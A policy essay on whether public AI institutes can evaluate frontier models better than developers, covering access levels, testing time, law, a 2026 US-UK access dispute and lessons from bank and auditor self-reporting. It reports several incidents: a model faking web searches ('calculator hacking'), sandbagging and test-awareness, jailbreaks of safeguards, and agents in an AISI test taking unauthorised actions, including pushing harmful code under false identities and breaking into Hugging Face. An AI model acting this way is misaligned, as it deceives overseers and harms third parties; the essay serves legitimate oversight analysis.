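Hiring skilled staff is mostly a matter of money and pay rules. Getting the data is harder. The law lets Fed examiners inspect a bank's books without the bank's consent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that AI developers, by contrast, decide who gets access to their models and in what form.

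A public institute can, however, compare models across companies in a way that no single company can. The useful number in the CAMEL study was a total across all banks, which no single bank could have calculated. AI companies are in a similar position because they cannot share their users' private conversations with one another. An institute that works with several of them can run the same test on rival models and notice when a weakness in one also appears in another. AISI already has some of this breadth, having tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic and announced a partnership with Microsoft in May 2026.

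So far, though, institutes have mostly pooled test results. Records of how people use the models may be more valuable, and in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated how much difference those records make. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an older model, removed the last answer from each and had an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checked the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about having used a tool. The researchers used the share of bad answers to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release.

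Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, compared forecasts of how often a chatbot misbehaves with the real rates. Forecasts based on OpenAI's own recent conversations were off by a factor of 1.75 on average. Those based on WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, were off by a factor of 2.44, so an outsider using only public data can get a rough idea of the real rates. Forecasts from public data were much less accurate for agents, which use tools and work through long tasks. Errors were about 37 times larger for the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely tied to agents than for the rest. Companies increasingly sell models as agents, so their private records are probably becoming more valuable.

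A permanent staff and a public mission carry over more easily. Staff who stay for years can test successive models in the same way, which makes the results comparable. They can also study risks that no customer will pay to have studied.

An institute's advantage over AI companies may also shrink, as the Fed's lead has, if it publishes its methods and the companies adopt them. That would be good for the public, but a later comparison with the companies might suggest that the institute had stopped being useful.

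### Where the comparison breaks down

Government statisticians later published an inflation figure for every quarter that the Fed's staff forecast. Most AI evaluations have no such result to be checked against. Suppose an institute reports that a model gives little help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. If no attack follows, the institute may have been right, or it may have been wrong and nobody tried. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that benchmark scores do not reliably predict how a model behaves in use, and that some models do worse in tests than they can outside them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that most tests examine one model in isolation, although many real uses involve several models, people and tools.

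Without outcomes to compare with their judgments, evaluators cannot learn from their mistakes, and nobody else can tell whether their work is good. Central banks are much easier to check. Official reviews of the Bank of England's forecasting appeared in 2012, 2015 and 2024, the last by Bernanke. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025) then compared the Bank's inflation forecasts with common benchmarks and found that they were still accurate by that standard, despite the large errors of recent years. An AI institute could do poor work for a decade without anyone being able to check it this way.

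Another difference is that the Fed and Wall Street both watched an economy that neither had built, whereas an AI developer builds its model, uses it internally for weeks or months, and then decides when to show it to the government. Bank supervision is a closer comparison. An examiner rarely knows a bank as well as its managers do, but can compare it with other banks and has no reason to hide a problem. On this view, a public institute may be useful even if it knows less about a model than the developer does.

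The Fed sets the interest rates that help determine inflation, and Sims suspected that much of its staff's forecasting lead came from knowing where rates were heading. In AI, the developer decides which safeguards to add, which tools to connect and when to release a model. If knowing its own plans helped the Fed, the same advantage in AI belongs to developers rather than government.

AI also changes faster. The Fed's staff have forecast the same few variables since the 1960s, so they have had decades to refine their methods. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of hacking tasks models could complete alone was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had cut that estimate to 4.7 months, which raised the implied yearly growth in task length from a factor of 2.8 to 5.9. Two newer models,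 Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends.

Rapid change in AI could make a public institute more useful, since the Fed's staff were furthest ahead when inflation was changing fastest. But the Fed could keep using its old methods as inflation changed, whereas AI evaluators have to keep replacing their tests. It is unclear which effect is stronger, and the Fed's record is not enough to determine this.

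### Outcomes that could be scored

The lack of outcomes is the most serious of these problems. Evaluators could partly fix it by writing down predictions before a model's release, so that someone else could check them afterwards.

| Prediction before release | Outcome | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Hours that an independent team will need to break the safeguards | Hours the team needed in the month after release | Someone has to pay the team |
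| Highest score on a secret set of tasks within six months | Best score anyone has reached by then | Testers have to keep trying new methods |
| Date by which some model will complete a particular task | Date on which one does | The task needs a precise definition |
| Rate of each kind of misbehaviour | Rate in real conversations | Only the developer has the conversations |

Predicting only whether a model's safeguards will be broken would be nearly useless. Users broke GPT-4's safeguards shortly after its release, and if the same happens to almost every model, every evaluator can predict it. The time and skill an attack takes vary much more.

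The second row of the table is a check for weak elicitation. After OpenAI released GPT-3, researchers discovered that the model did much better on many tasks if the prompt led it to reason step by step. Even a careful evaluator would have underestimated GPT-3 before that discovery. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker, cites such later improvements as a reason why evaluation results are hard to interpret and future ones hard to predict. An evaluator who expects improvements of this kind can include a margin in the prediction and check later whether it was big enough.

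Some evaluators already make dated predictions. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it tried to set an upper limit on what the company's models could do over the next six months. Anyone could check that limit once the six months were over. Vaguer predictions are harder to check. The *AI 2027 Tracker* grades 53 predictions from *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress. It counts 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, but lists 22 as "emerging" or "not yet testable".

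Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports on a survey of 421 people, mostly junior AI professionals. Their median forecasts were close on several benchmarks but too low on hacking, at 62% on a test where the best model reached 82%. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for biological, chemical and nuclear risk from medium to high, which it did. Governments have specialist knowledge in these areas, so a public institute may be able to add something there. The risk rating is a poor outcome for scoring, though, because OpenAI decides it, and whoever measures the outcomes should not be one of the parties being compared.

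### Attempts at scoring so far

The OpenAI study by Williams and colleagues comes closest to a scored record like the Fed's. The researchers recorded their predictions for GPT-5.4 before looking at how it had behaved in real use, although they had updated their method after its release. They compared their forecasts with those from a standard safety test, made from old conversations in which a model had misbehaved, and with the naive prediction that each kind of misbehaviour would be as common as with the previous model.

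The new method beat the standard safety test, narrowly enough that chance could explain the difference (p = 0.047). It did not beat the naive prediction overall, but it was closer on eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rates had changed by at least half. Similarly, inflation forecasters found last year's figure hard to beat in calm years and a poor guide when inflation moved. AI evaluators should therefore also have to beat a naive prediction, but a test covering only small upgrades would make skilled evaluators look useless.

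The largest forecasting error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had run a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. The study has a weakness as a model for public scoring, because OpenAI made the predictions, held the data and ran the software that graded the answers.

Chan proposes in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour* that regulators score how well developers predict their own models' behaviour. A developer would submit its test results, and the regulator would write new tests of a similar kind. The developer's staff would then predict whether the model would pass each new test, working in a monitored room where they could not run it. If they did little better than a coin toss, the regulator would have reason to doubt the developer's safety claims and could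 ask for more testing. Chan suggests that a regulator could also take such a test itself.

He raises two objections to the idea. Running more tests may be simpler than predicting their results, and everyone may be equally bad at prediction, in which case scoring would not help a government decide whom to trust. Scoring could also create bad incentives. Underestimating a dangerous model does more harm than overestimating it, but a regulator that punished only underestimates would encourage developers to exaggerate.

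A competition at a Stanford laboratory tested a narrower skill. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026) invited people to submit software that predicts which questions an AI system will answer correctly, given its results on a few others. The competition did not measure how well tests predict what happens after release.

None of these projects compares a public institute's predictions with a developer's for the same models, and nobody else appears to have done so.

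### The encompassing test for AI

The comparison would use the same regression that economists ran on the Fed, with one observation for each model:

outcome = a + b₁ × public prediction + b₂ × industry prediction + error

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer predicts its new model will solve at most 40 of 100 hacking tasks within six months of release, and a public institute predicts 55. Six months later, the best result is 60. One such case would be too little evidence, but if this happened repeatedly, b₁ would be well above zero, and a minister would learn something from the institute that the developer's report did not contain. If b₁ were about zero, the institute would be adding nothing to industry's predictions, however thorough its tests.

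The number of models needed depends on how much the institute knows that developers do not. This can be measured as the share of the variation in developers' errors that the institute's predictions could remove. In Sims's figures for 1979–95, replacing the private inflation forecast with the Fed staff's would have cut the average squared error by about 43%. The table shows roughly how many models would give an 80% chance of detecting a lead of a given size at the 5% significance level. It assumes 20 releases a year. OpenAI released four models in its GPT-5 series in about eight months, so three or four companies at that pace would release about 20 a year.

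| Share of developers' errors the institute could remove | Models needed | Time at 20 models a year |
|---|---|---|
| 43% (as for the Fed's staff in 1979–95) | 16 | 10 months |
| 25% | 29 | 1½ years |
| 10% | 76 | almost 4 years |
| 5% | 155 | almost 8 years |

A lead as big as the Fed's would show up quickly, but a small one would take so long to detect that the models, the tests and most of the staff would have changed by then, and the result would no longer apply to the institute.

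These figures are optimistic in treating every model as independent evidence. Successive models from one company are similar, so a mistake about one tends to recur with the next. Making many predictions per model helps with the shortage of data. With 20 predictions per model and a correlation of 0.3 between errors on the same model, each model would count as about three independent observations. The 76 observations in the third row would then take about 26 models, or 16 months.

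### Keeping the test fair

The two sets of predictions have to be independent. The Fed's five-year secrecy rule helped ensure this for inflation forecasts. An institute and a developer could each file a sealed prediction with a third party before seeing the other's. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed standard for reporting AI evaluations, already includes much of the paperwork, as it calls for evaluators to register their hypotheses, decision rules and expected results before running a test.

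Some of a good institute's predictions will also look wrong because developers act on them. For example, if the institute warns a developer that attackers will break a model's safeguards within a day, the developer may fix the weakness first. Central banks have a similar problem, since a forecast of high inflation can lead to the interest rate rise that prevents it. They deal with it by making forecasts conditional on a particular path for policy. AI evaluators could limit each prediction to the exact version they tested, and an independent team could later check it by attacking a preserved copy.

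Someone also has to record outcomes from the start. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) warns that information about failures and usage may otherwise be impossible to recover. Developers hold most of that information. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) suggests that members of the public report problems with an AI system to an organisation that looks for patterns in the reports. This would give an institute some outcome data without a developer's cooperation. But people report only the problems they notice, and it is hard to estimate how common a problem is from the number of reports unless the developer also discloses how many people used the model.

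## What do developers know that governments do not?

AI developers keep users' conversations private, along with what their unreleased models can do, how they trained them, what went wrong along the way, and how much effort they put into their own tests. A government can learn some of this by testing a model itself, but for the rest it needs the company's documents or a conversation with the people who built the model.

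### What only the developer knows

A developer may never offer the most capable version of a model for general sale. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 share an underlying model, but only vetted US organisations can use Mythos, which does cybersecurity and biology work that Fable blocks. Testing Fable shows little about what the same model can do without the blocks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can also do harm without ever reaching a customer, for example if someone steals it.

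Developers know how they trained their models. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* credits the model's better behaviour to changes ranging from the mix of training data to how its answers were graded in reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards good answers. Without the details of these changes, an outsider cannot tell whether the model behaves better everywhere or mainly in situations that resemble its training.

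Internal test results matter most when the verdict is close. In the system card it released with Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with novel chemical and biological weapons. It said this judgement was much less clear than for previous models, and thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Other experts with the same raw results might have decided differently. They would also need to know how much effort the testers had put into drawing out the model's abilities.

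Incidents are hard to judge from outside too. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that, judging by tests it ran afterwards, its commercial safeguards at the time would have prevented the incident. Checking this would require the attack logs, the old safeguards and the design of the later tests.

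Some problems are so rare that only the developer is likely to see them. In its system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic described one group of unwanted actions that appeared in fewer than 0.01% of the model outputs it monitored. At a rate of one in 10,000, a tester would need about 30,000 outputs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. A government could pay to generate that many, but they would come from invented tasks, not real customer requests.

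### What each level of access can settle

Evaluators differ in how much of the model they can access, how much the company tells them and how long they have. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sets out the options in detail. To see what each kind of access adds, suppose a new model answers none of 50 difficult questions about making a dangerous pathogen, and a minister wants to know whether that is reassuring.

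A poor result on a test run through the public interface does not show that a model lacks a capability. The model may refuse questions it could answer, or a separate filter may block its answers. Limits on questions per customer may also leave too few answers for reliable statistics. This kind of test shows what an ordinary user can get without much effort, and it comes after the release, when any harm may already have begun.

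A **version without safeguards** removes much of this ambiguity. Companies can supply a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse, and can switch off the filters. If this version also scores zero, refusals are not the reason, though the evaluator may still have asked in the wrong way. If it scores 40, the company's safety case depends almost entirely on its safeguards, and the evaluator knows to spend the remaining time attacking them.

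**Visible reasoning** helps with that problem. Many models write out steps before they answer, and companies often hide the full text from customers. An evaluator who can read it may find that the model misread the questions, came within one step of the answer or held back on purpose. The model may also have noticed that it was being tested, a concern Apollo Research raised about Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed low rates of deception in Apollo's tests. But the written steps do not always reflect how a model reached its answer, so reasoning that shows none of these problems is only moderately good evidence that they are absent.

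With **fine-tuning**, the evaluator trains the model further on chosen examples and then repeats the test. This shows what a thief, or a customer allowed to fine-tune the model, could get out of it. If a few hundred examples raise the score from zero to 30, the ability was there all along. Companies that allow fine-tuning often also share the probabilities that the model assigns to possible answers. If the model would give a particular short, dangerous answer once in 1,000 attempts, an evaluator who asks 100 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it, but can read its probability directly if the company shares it.

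Access to **internals** lets an evaluator inspect and alter the calculations inside the model. This is the best available way to look for hidden behaviours such as backdoors, which ordinary querying has proved unreliable at finding. Charnock and colleagues note that information cannot make up for a lack of this access, since even an evaluator with the entire training set would find some backdoors very hard to detect from the outside.

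**Documents and staff** provide information about the company. Training records might show that the developer removed pathogen research from the data, which would make the score of zero more believable. Transcripts of the company's own tests might show that its experts got a much higher score. Interviews and governance records can show whether managers followed their own safety policy. Brundage and colleagues define four levels of assurance for such audits, and an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level. They think the top two levels are not yet feasible and the best current practice reaches the first.

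Most outside evaluators work near the bottom of this range. Charnock and colleagues found that companies often let evaluators only query a model, sometimes with its reasoning visible, and share information that evaluators frequently cannot verify. Government institutes have sometimes had much more access. According to Ticong, Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with internal security information and data on its filters.

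### Time

Deep access does little for evaluators who lack the time to use it. Outside evaluators had about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, and Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

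Within a week, evaluators can run their existing tests and look for obvious weaknesses, but they usually cannot write new tests, build tools suited to the model or repeat a run that failed for technical reasons.

SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* summarises results for Fable 5 that show how findings depend on how long evaluators spend testing. AISI needed a few hours with the launch version to find a jailbreak (a way past the safeguards) for single questions about exploiting software flaws. After about two days, it had extended the method to malicious tasks with several steps. Trajectory Labs, a private evaluator, worked for five days on an earlier version of the safeguards before it got the model to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. A team with only an afternoon might have reported that the safeguards held.

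Longer tests can delay a developer's release, and they take up the time of staff who support the evaluators. Companies also keep changing a model until shortly before launch, so the version an evaluator tested for a month may differ from the one on sale. A permanent institute can reduce these problems by writing its tests between releases, so that it spends the testing week running them.

### What the law lets governments demand

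AISI and CAISI both depend on voluntary agreements for access. A spokesperson told Axios in May 2026 that the 2024 American agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI were continuing on updated terms (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). The voluntary framework in the president's June order allows up to 30 days to vet a model before release. By August the administration had decided to review only closed models, and TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) describes its enforcement plans as unclear.

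| Government | What developers must provide | Can officials insist on testing a model? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | Nothing specific to frontier models | No | – |
| US (federal) | Reports of security incidents, according to a White House task force (October 2026) | No | – |
| California | A published safety framework, a report with each new model, notice of serious incidents within 15 days, and regular summaries of risks from models in internal use | No | $1 million per violation |
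| New York (from January 2027) | A published safety framework and notice of serious incidents within 72 hours | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| EU | Technical documentation and any information the Commission requests to check compliance | Yes, for models on the EU market | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies in full to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Unusually, it covers models that a company uses only internally, which outsiders cannot test. New York's RAISE Act is similar. Under both laws, officials receive the company's own account, but neither law sets up a way to check it.

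The EU has the strongest powers on paper. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Commission can evaluate a model and demand access, including to source code, if the company's documents do not settle whether it complies or if the Commission wants to investigate a serious risk to the EU as a whole. These powers mainly help after a release, because they cover models already on the European market. For tests before release, the Code of Practice asks companies to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access but does not define the word. Charnock and colleagues think it could mean anything from simple queries with minimal information to full access to a model's internals, depending on the model.

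The US federal government cannot easily force a developer to hand over a model, but it has shown that it can stop a company from sharing one. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic took both offline days after unveiling them. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reported that two weeks later the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5. OpenAI restricted its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to customers the administration had approved. By July, both companies needed government approval for the partners in their restricted cybersecurity programmes, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). The White House called this arrangement voluntary, but people familiar with it disputed that.

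### The dispute over AISI's early access

In early September 2026, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to a set of US organisations without first submitting it to AISI. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reported that the company had never bypassed the institute before. Anthropic said that it was working with the US government to widen access, including to international partners. In the same period, AISI tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most advanced model. The Cabinet Office said only that the institute continued to work closely with its industry partners, including Anthropic.

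On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg the next day, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates US cybersecurity policy. A senior official said the administration wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that it applied the same policy to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

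That explanation does not fit earlier events. AISI had tested Mythos 5 during the summer, although only selected US organisations could use the model, and had just tested Astra. Either the policy was newer than the official suggested or the administration had applied it unevenly. It is also unclear when the request reached the companies. Mythos 5.1 may have been the first model the request affected, or Anthropic may have made a separate decision.

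The request covered some of the autumn's major releases. Two days before Politico's report, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026).

On 11 October, 17 days after the first report, the Telegraph reported that the White House had reversed the request. Neither the administration nor the companies immediately commented when Reuters asked, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) attributes the change to behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister. The next day Narayan was due to give a speech in London arguing that the frontier labs could not be left to regulate themselves.

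Britain's AISI was the best-funded government AI institute in the world, but it lost early access to leading models because another government asked two companies to withhold them. AISI could still test a model after release, but, as Ticong notes, it missed the period when the developer could most easily change the safeguards. It regained access through diplomacy, and could lose it again if a government made a similar request.

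A British law requiring access would have solved only part of this. Parliament could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, which would give AISI leverage over any company that wanted British customers. But Mythos 5.1 was available only to American organisations, so a ban on British sales would not have affected it. The Commission would have had the same difficulty, although it could perhaps have gained access to the underlying model through Fable 5.1 if Anthropic sold that in Europe. Other governments therefore depend partly on the American government for early access, whatever laws they pass.

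AISI's capacity was still of some use during those weeks. It could still test open-weight models, which no one can withhold from it, and its staff and tests were ready when access returned.

### Could developers simply brief governments?

Briefings are quick and inexpensive, and the person giving one may know the model better than any evaluator could after a week. They have also worked. Government concern about AI hacking rose sharply in 2026 after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good at finding software flaws that attackers could exploit. The warning reached officials early and alarmed them enough to act.

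The response to that warning shows the limits of briefings. According to IFP, after Mythos was released, the White House hastily assembled a task force, and the Treasury and the Federal Reserve called bank chiefs to an impromptu meeting. Weeks later, the agency that defends critical infrastructure still did not have access to the model. Officials also had to judge how serious the threat was, and the warning came from a company selling the product. Some of the president's allies blamed Anthropic for the extra scrutiny that followed. If the government had had its own test results, officials could have checked whether the company was exaggerating.

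IFP finds that briefings to policymakers are infrequent and tend to be "high-level and sanitized." It attributes the infrequency to a shortage of experts, so inviting companies more often would not help much by itself. Officials who have never tested a model do not know to ask how many attempts it had at each task, or whether the reported score came from the version with safeguards. A company also cannot easily brief officials on whether attackers could exploit the AI inside a classified government network that its staff are not allowed to see.

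A briefing has these limits even if the company is completely honest. In a more formal version, the company confirms or denies specific statements. When METR evaluated an OpenAI model in 2025, the company attested that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. An evaluator learns more from this than from a general briefing, because a false statement would be easy to identify later. But METR needed findings of its own before OpenAI could confirm them.

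### The security case for limiting access

Each additional person with deep access to a model could leak its secrets or misuse it. Evaluators who attack a company's filters learn ways to defeat them, and evaluators who receive a model's answer probabilities can work out parts of its design. Someone who tests for several companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. An institute that knows the weaknesses of every leading model would be an obvious target for foreign spies.

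AISI's own work shows that the danger is real. In the summer of 2026, the institute reported 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking test, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. One agent tried to slip harmful code into a real open-source project, using made-up identities to win over its maintainer. AISI had deliberately connected the agents to the internet and turned off Anthropic's safeguards. A human rejected the code, and investigators found no harm outside the test. Anthropic paused some external cybersecurity evaluations and tightened its controls. By Ticong's account, this happened only weeks before the company withheld Mythos 5.1, and the two may be connected.

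Better procedures can reduce most of these risks. Evaluators can study a model's internals at the company's offices, or through a controlled interface while the model stays on the developer's servers. Companies can issue temporary accounts, log everything evaluators do, and show the most sensitive documents only on site to a few team members. Banks, drug companies and other firms already let outsiders see confidential material under similar rules. Charnock and colleagues think such measures would probably contain the risks, but their paper relies on comparisons with other industries, not on a trial with a frontier model.

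Theft from the developers may be the larger danger. Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, has said the AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, keeping British testers out does little to protect the models, though it does protect knowledge of how to get past their safeguards.

The White House's stated reason was narrower. A model that finds software flaws quickly could expose American systems before their owners have repaired them, so there is a case for letting US agencies use it first. That would justify a delay of days or weeks, and the June framework already allows 30 days. It is a weaker reason to keep a model from an allied government's testers after American organisations have started using it.

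Security concerns also affect who should do the testing. Government evaluators can work in classified facilities, hold security clearances and face prosecution if they leak state secrets, while private evaluators usually promise confidentiality in a contract. A developer that hesitates to give outsiders deep access so has less reason to refuse a public institute, if the institute can keep its own tests under control.

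## Can industry-run evaluations be relied on?

Most of the evidence about frontier models comes from their developers, who run their own tests and usually choose the outsiders who check them. A government that accepts these results saves a lot of money, but loses accuracy to the extent that companies' interests distort their measurements. AI is too new for there to be clear evidence of how much this happens, but banks and factories have been reporting on their own risks for much longer.

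### Why developers might be the best testers

Developers' head start in knowledge and access matters most for dangers that appear long before release. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an early stage of development, and Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that tests of the finished model could not have caught this. Developers also have a commercial reason to find out what a model can do, since better ways of drawing out its abilities also make a better product.

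Developers also have a lot to lose if their evaluations are wrong. A model that helped someone commit a serious attack could bring lawsuits and new regulation. California's frontier AI law forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, although it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

These incentives are weakest for rare or delayed harms. A bad test hurts a company's reputation only if someone notices the error and traces it back to the test. If a chatbot gives a terrorist slightly better advice, probably nobody will connect the attack to an evaluation that ended a week early. An alarming result can hurt the company much sooner, by delaying a launch or requiring it to pay for stronger safeguards.

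### What happens when companies measure their own risk

Banks must fund part of their lending with shareholders' money, called capital, which absorbs losses when borrowers fail to repay. Under the international Basel II rules, large banks may use their own models to estimate the chance that a borrower will default. A higher estimate means the bank needs more capital, which is expensive. Banks know their borrowers much better than officials do, but they gain from reporting low estimates.

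Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared banks' risk estimates for loans they had made jointly. The banks were assessing the same borrower at the same time, so their estimates should have been similar. Instead, they varied considerably, and banks with less capital tended to report lower ones. The working-paper version, Plosser and Santos (2014), *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, covers 15 banks and 14,870 loans from 2010 to 2013. In that version, the gap between a bank with little capital and one with plenty was as large as one percentage point, which could change the capital the rules required for a typical loan by about a third.

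This comparison cannot show which bank was right, and banks with little capital might just be more optimistic. But the pattern also held when Plosser and Santos allowed for lasting differences between banks, such as their attitudes to risk. The low-capital banks' estimates also explained the loans' interest rates less well, which suggests that these banks put less of what they knew into the numbers they gave regulators.

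Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, compared German banks' estimates of defaults with actual defaults. The banks switched to the new rules one loan portfolio at a time, as the supervisor approved each model. In a given year, one bank's estimate for a company might help determine that bank's capital requirement while another bank's estimate for the same company did not. Estimates were 22 to 29% lower when they were used to set capital requirements, which reduced those requirements by 12.5 to 17.5%. Yet losses and interest rates on those loans were as high or higher, so the banks seem to have known that the loans were risky. Replacing the banks' estimates with actual default rates would have raised their required capital by €34.7 billion, or 76%.

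Estimates for existing loans did not change significantly when the loans moved to the new system, so the bias does not seem to have come from anyone revising old estimates downward. The underestimates were worst for loans made after the reform. Each bank had many models with thousands of parameters between them, and a series of small, defensible choices could have tilted the results. The supervisor's approval of all the models did not prevent the problem.

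Hiring an outside auditor does not necessarily solve the problem either. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential had to hire and pay a private auditor to measure their emissions. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that often cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements, even though they needed a new certificate every two years and could lose it for a false report.

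*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial with 473 of these factories. About half kept the old system. For the others, the researchers picked the auditor at random and paid a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the readings without warning, and in the second year the more accurate auditors earned more.

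Under the old system, 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a factory meeting the pollution limit, and many were just below it. The reforms cut these false readings by 80%. They also closed 50% to 70% of the average gap between the auditors' readings and the engineers'. The factories, especially the dirtiest ones, then reduced their pollution.

Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the reformed one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not just from which auditors were chosen. The trial cannot show which of the four reforms mattered most, because every factory in the reformed group got all of them. Duflo and colleagues also warn that the findings may not apply to other sectors.

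In aviation, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) similarly authorises some Boeing employees to do certification work on its behalf. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly forced their noses down. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), authorised employees had on several occasions failed to alert the FAA to possible safety problems. Boeing had also withheld the results of a simulator test in which its own pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an MCAS malfunction, although federal guidelines assume four. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process, but that the FAA did not fully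 understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The case shows that officials can approve a product without understanding the evidence for it, but it cannot show how often delegation fails, and the FAA had an excellent safety record before the crashes.

AI developers are in a similar position to the banks, because a dangerous result in one of their own tests can require them to add safeguards or hold back a model. The banks' estimates were still useful, since a figure that is 25% too low is much better than no figure. But researchers could measure the banks' bias because other banks had rated the same loans and borrowers later defaulted or repaid. Nobody seems to have measured the equivalent bias in AI developers' tests, so readers of their reports do not know how much to correct for.

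### What developers have reported so far

Many developers have published safety frameworks, which set out the tests they will run and the results that would lead them to act. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best parts of its rivals' frameworks would have reached only 52%. Nuclear power's standards may be too strict for some AI products, and a framework shows what a company has promised, not how well it tests. But a company with vague commitments can more easily decide afterwards that a result was acceptable.

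Testing time has sometimes been short. In April 2025, Criddle reported in the Financial Times that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test its newest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that it had made its tests more efficient, partly through automation. That may be true of routine tests, but it is less convincing for a new kind of risk that takes human experts weeks to explore. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, asked companies in a survey for the longest continuous access they had given an outside evaluator before a release. One answered more than three weeks and another more than two.

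Companies have also changed their own rules. In April 2025, OpenAI revised its framework, removing persuasion from the list of risks it tracks and adding that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. The following month, about a week before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic narrowed the security standard the model had to meet to exclude sophisticated insiders. Both companies put these changes in writing, and frameworks should change as developers learn more. But changing a standard just before a product has to meet it invites the suspicion that the developer gave the launch priority over the standard.

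Companies sometimes publish evaluation results late or present their models too favorably. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but didn't publish a model card, a short report on the model's abilities and risks, until about three weeks later. In April 2025, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 model ranked second on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose between answers from two anonymous models. Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation. The downloadable version later ranked below 30th.

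Singh, Nan and colleagues found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on Chatbot Arena before launching Llama 4. Picking the best score from that many attempts inflates it even if nobody cheats. If all 27 variants were equally good and luck moved each score up or down by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score would be about 20 points too high on average.

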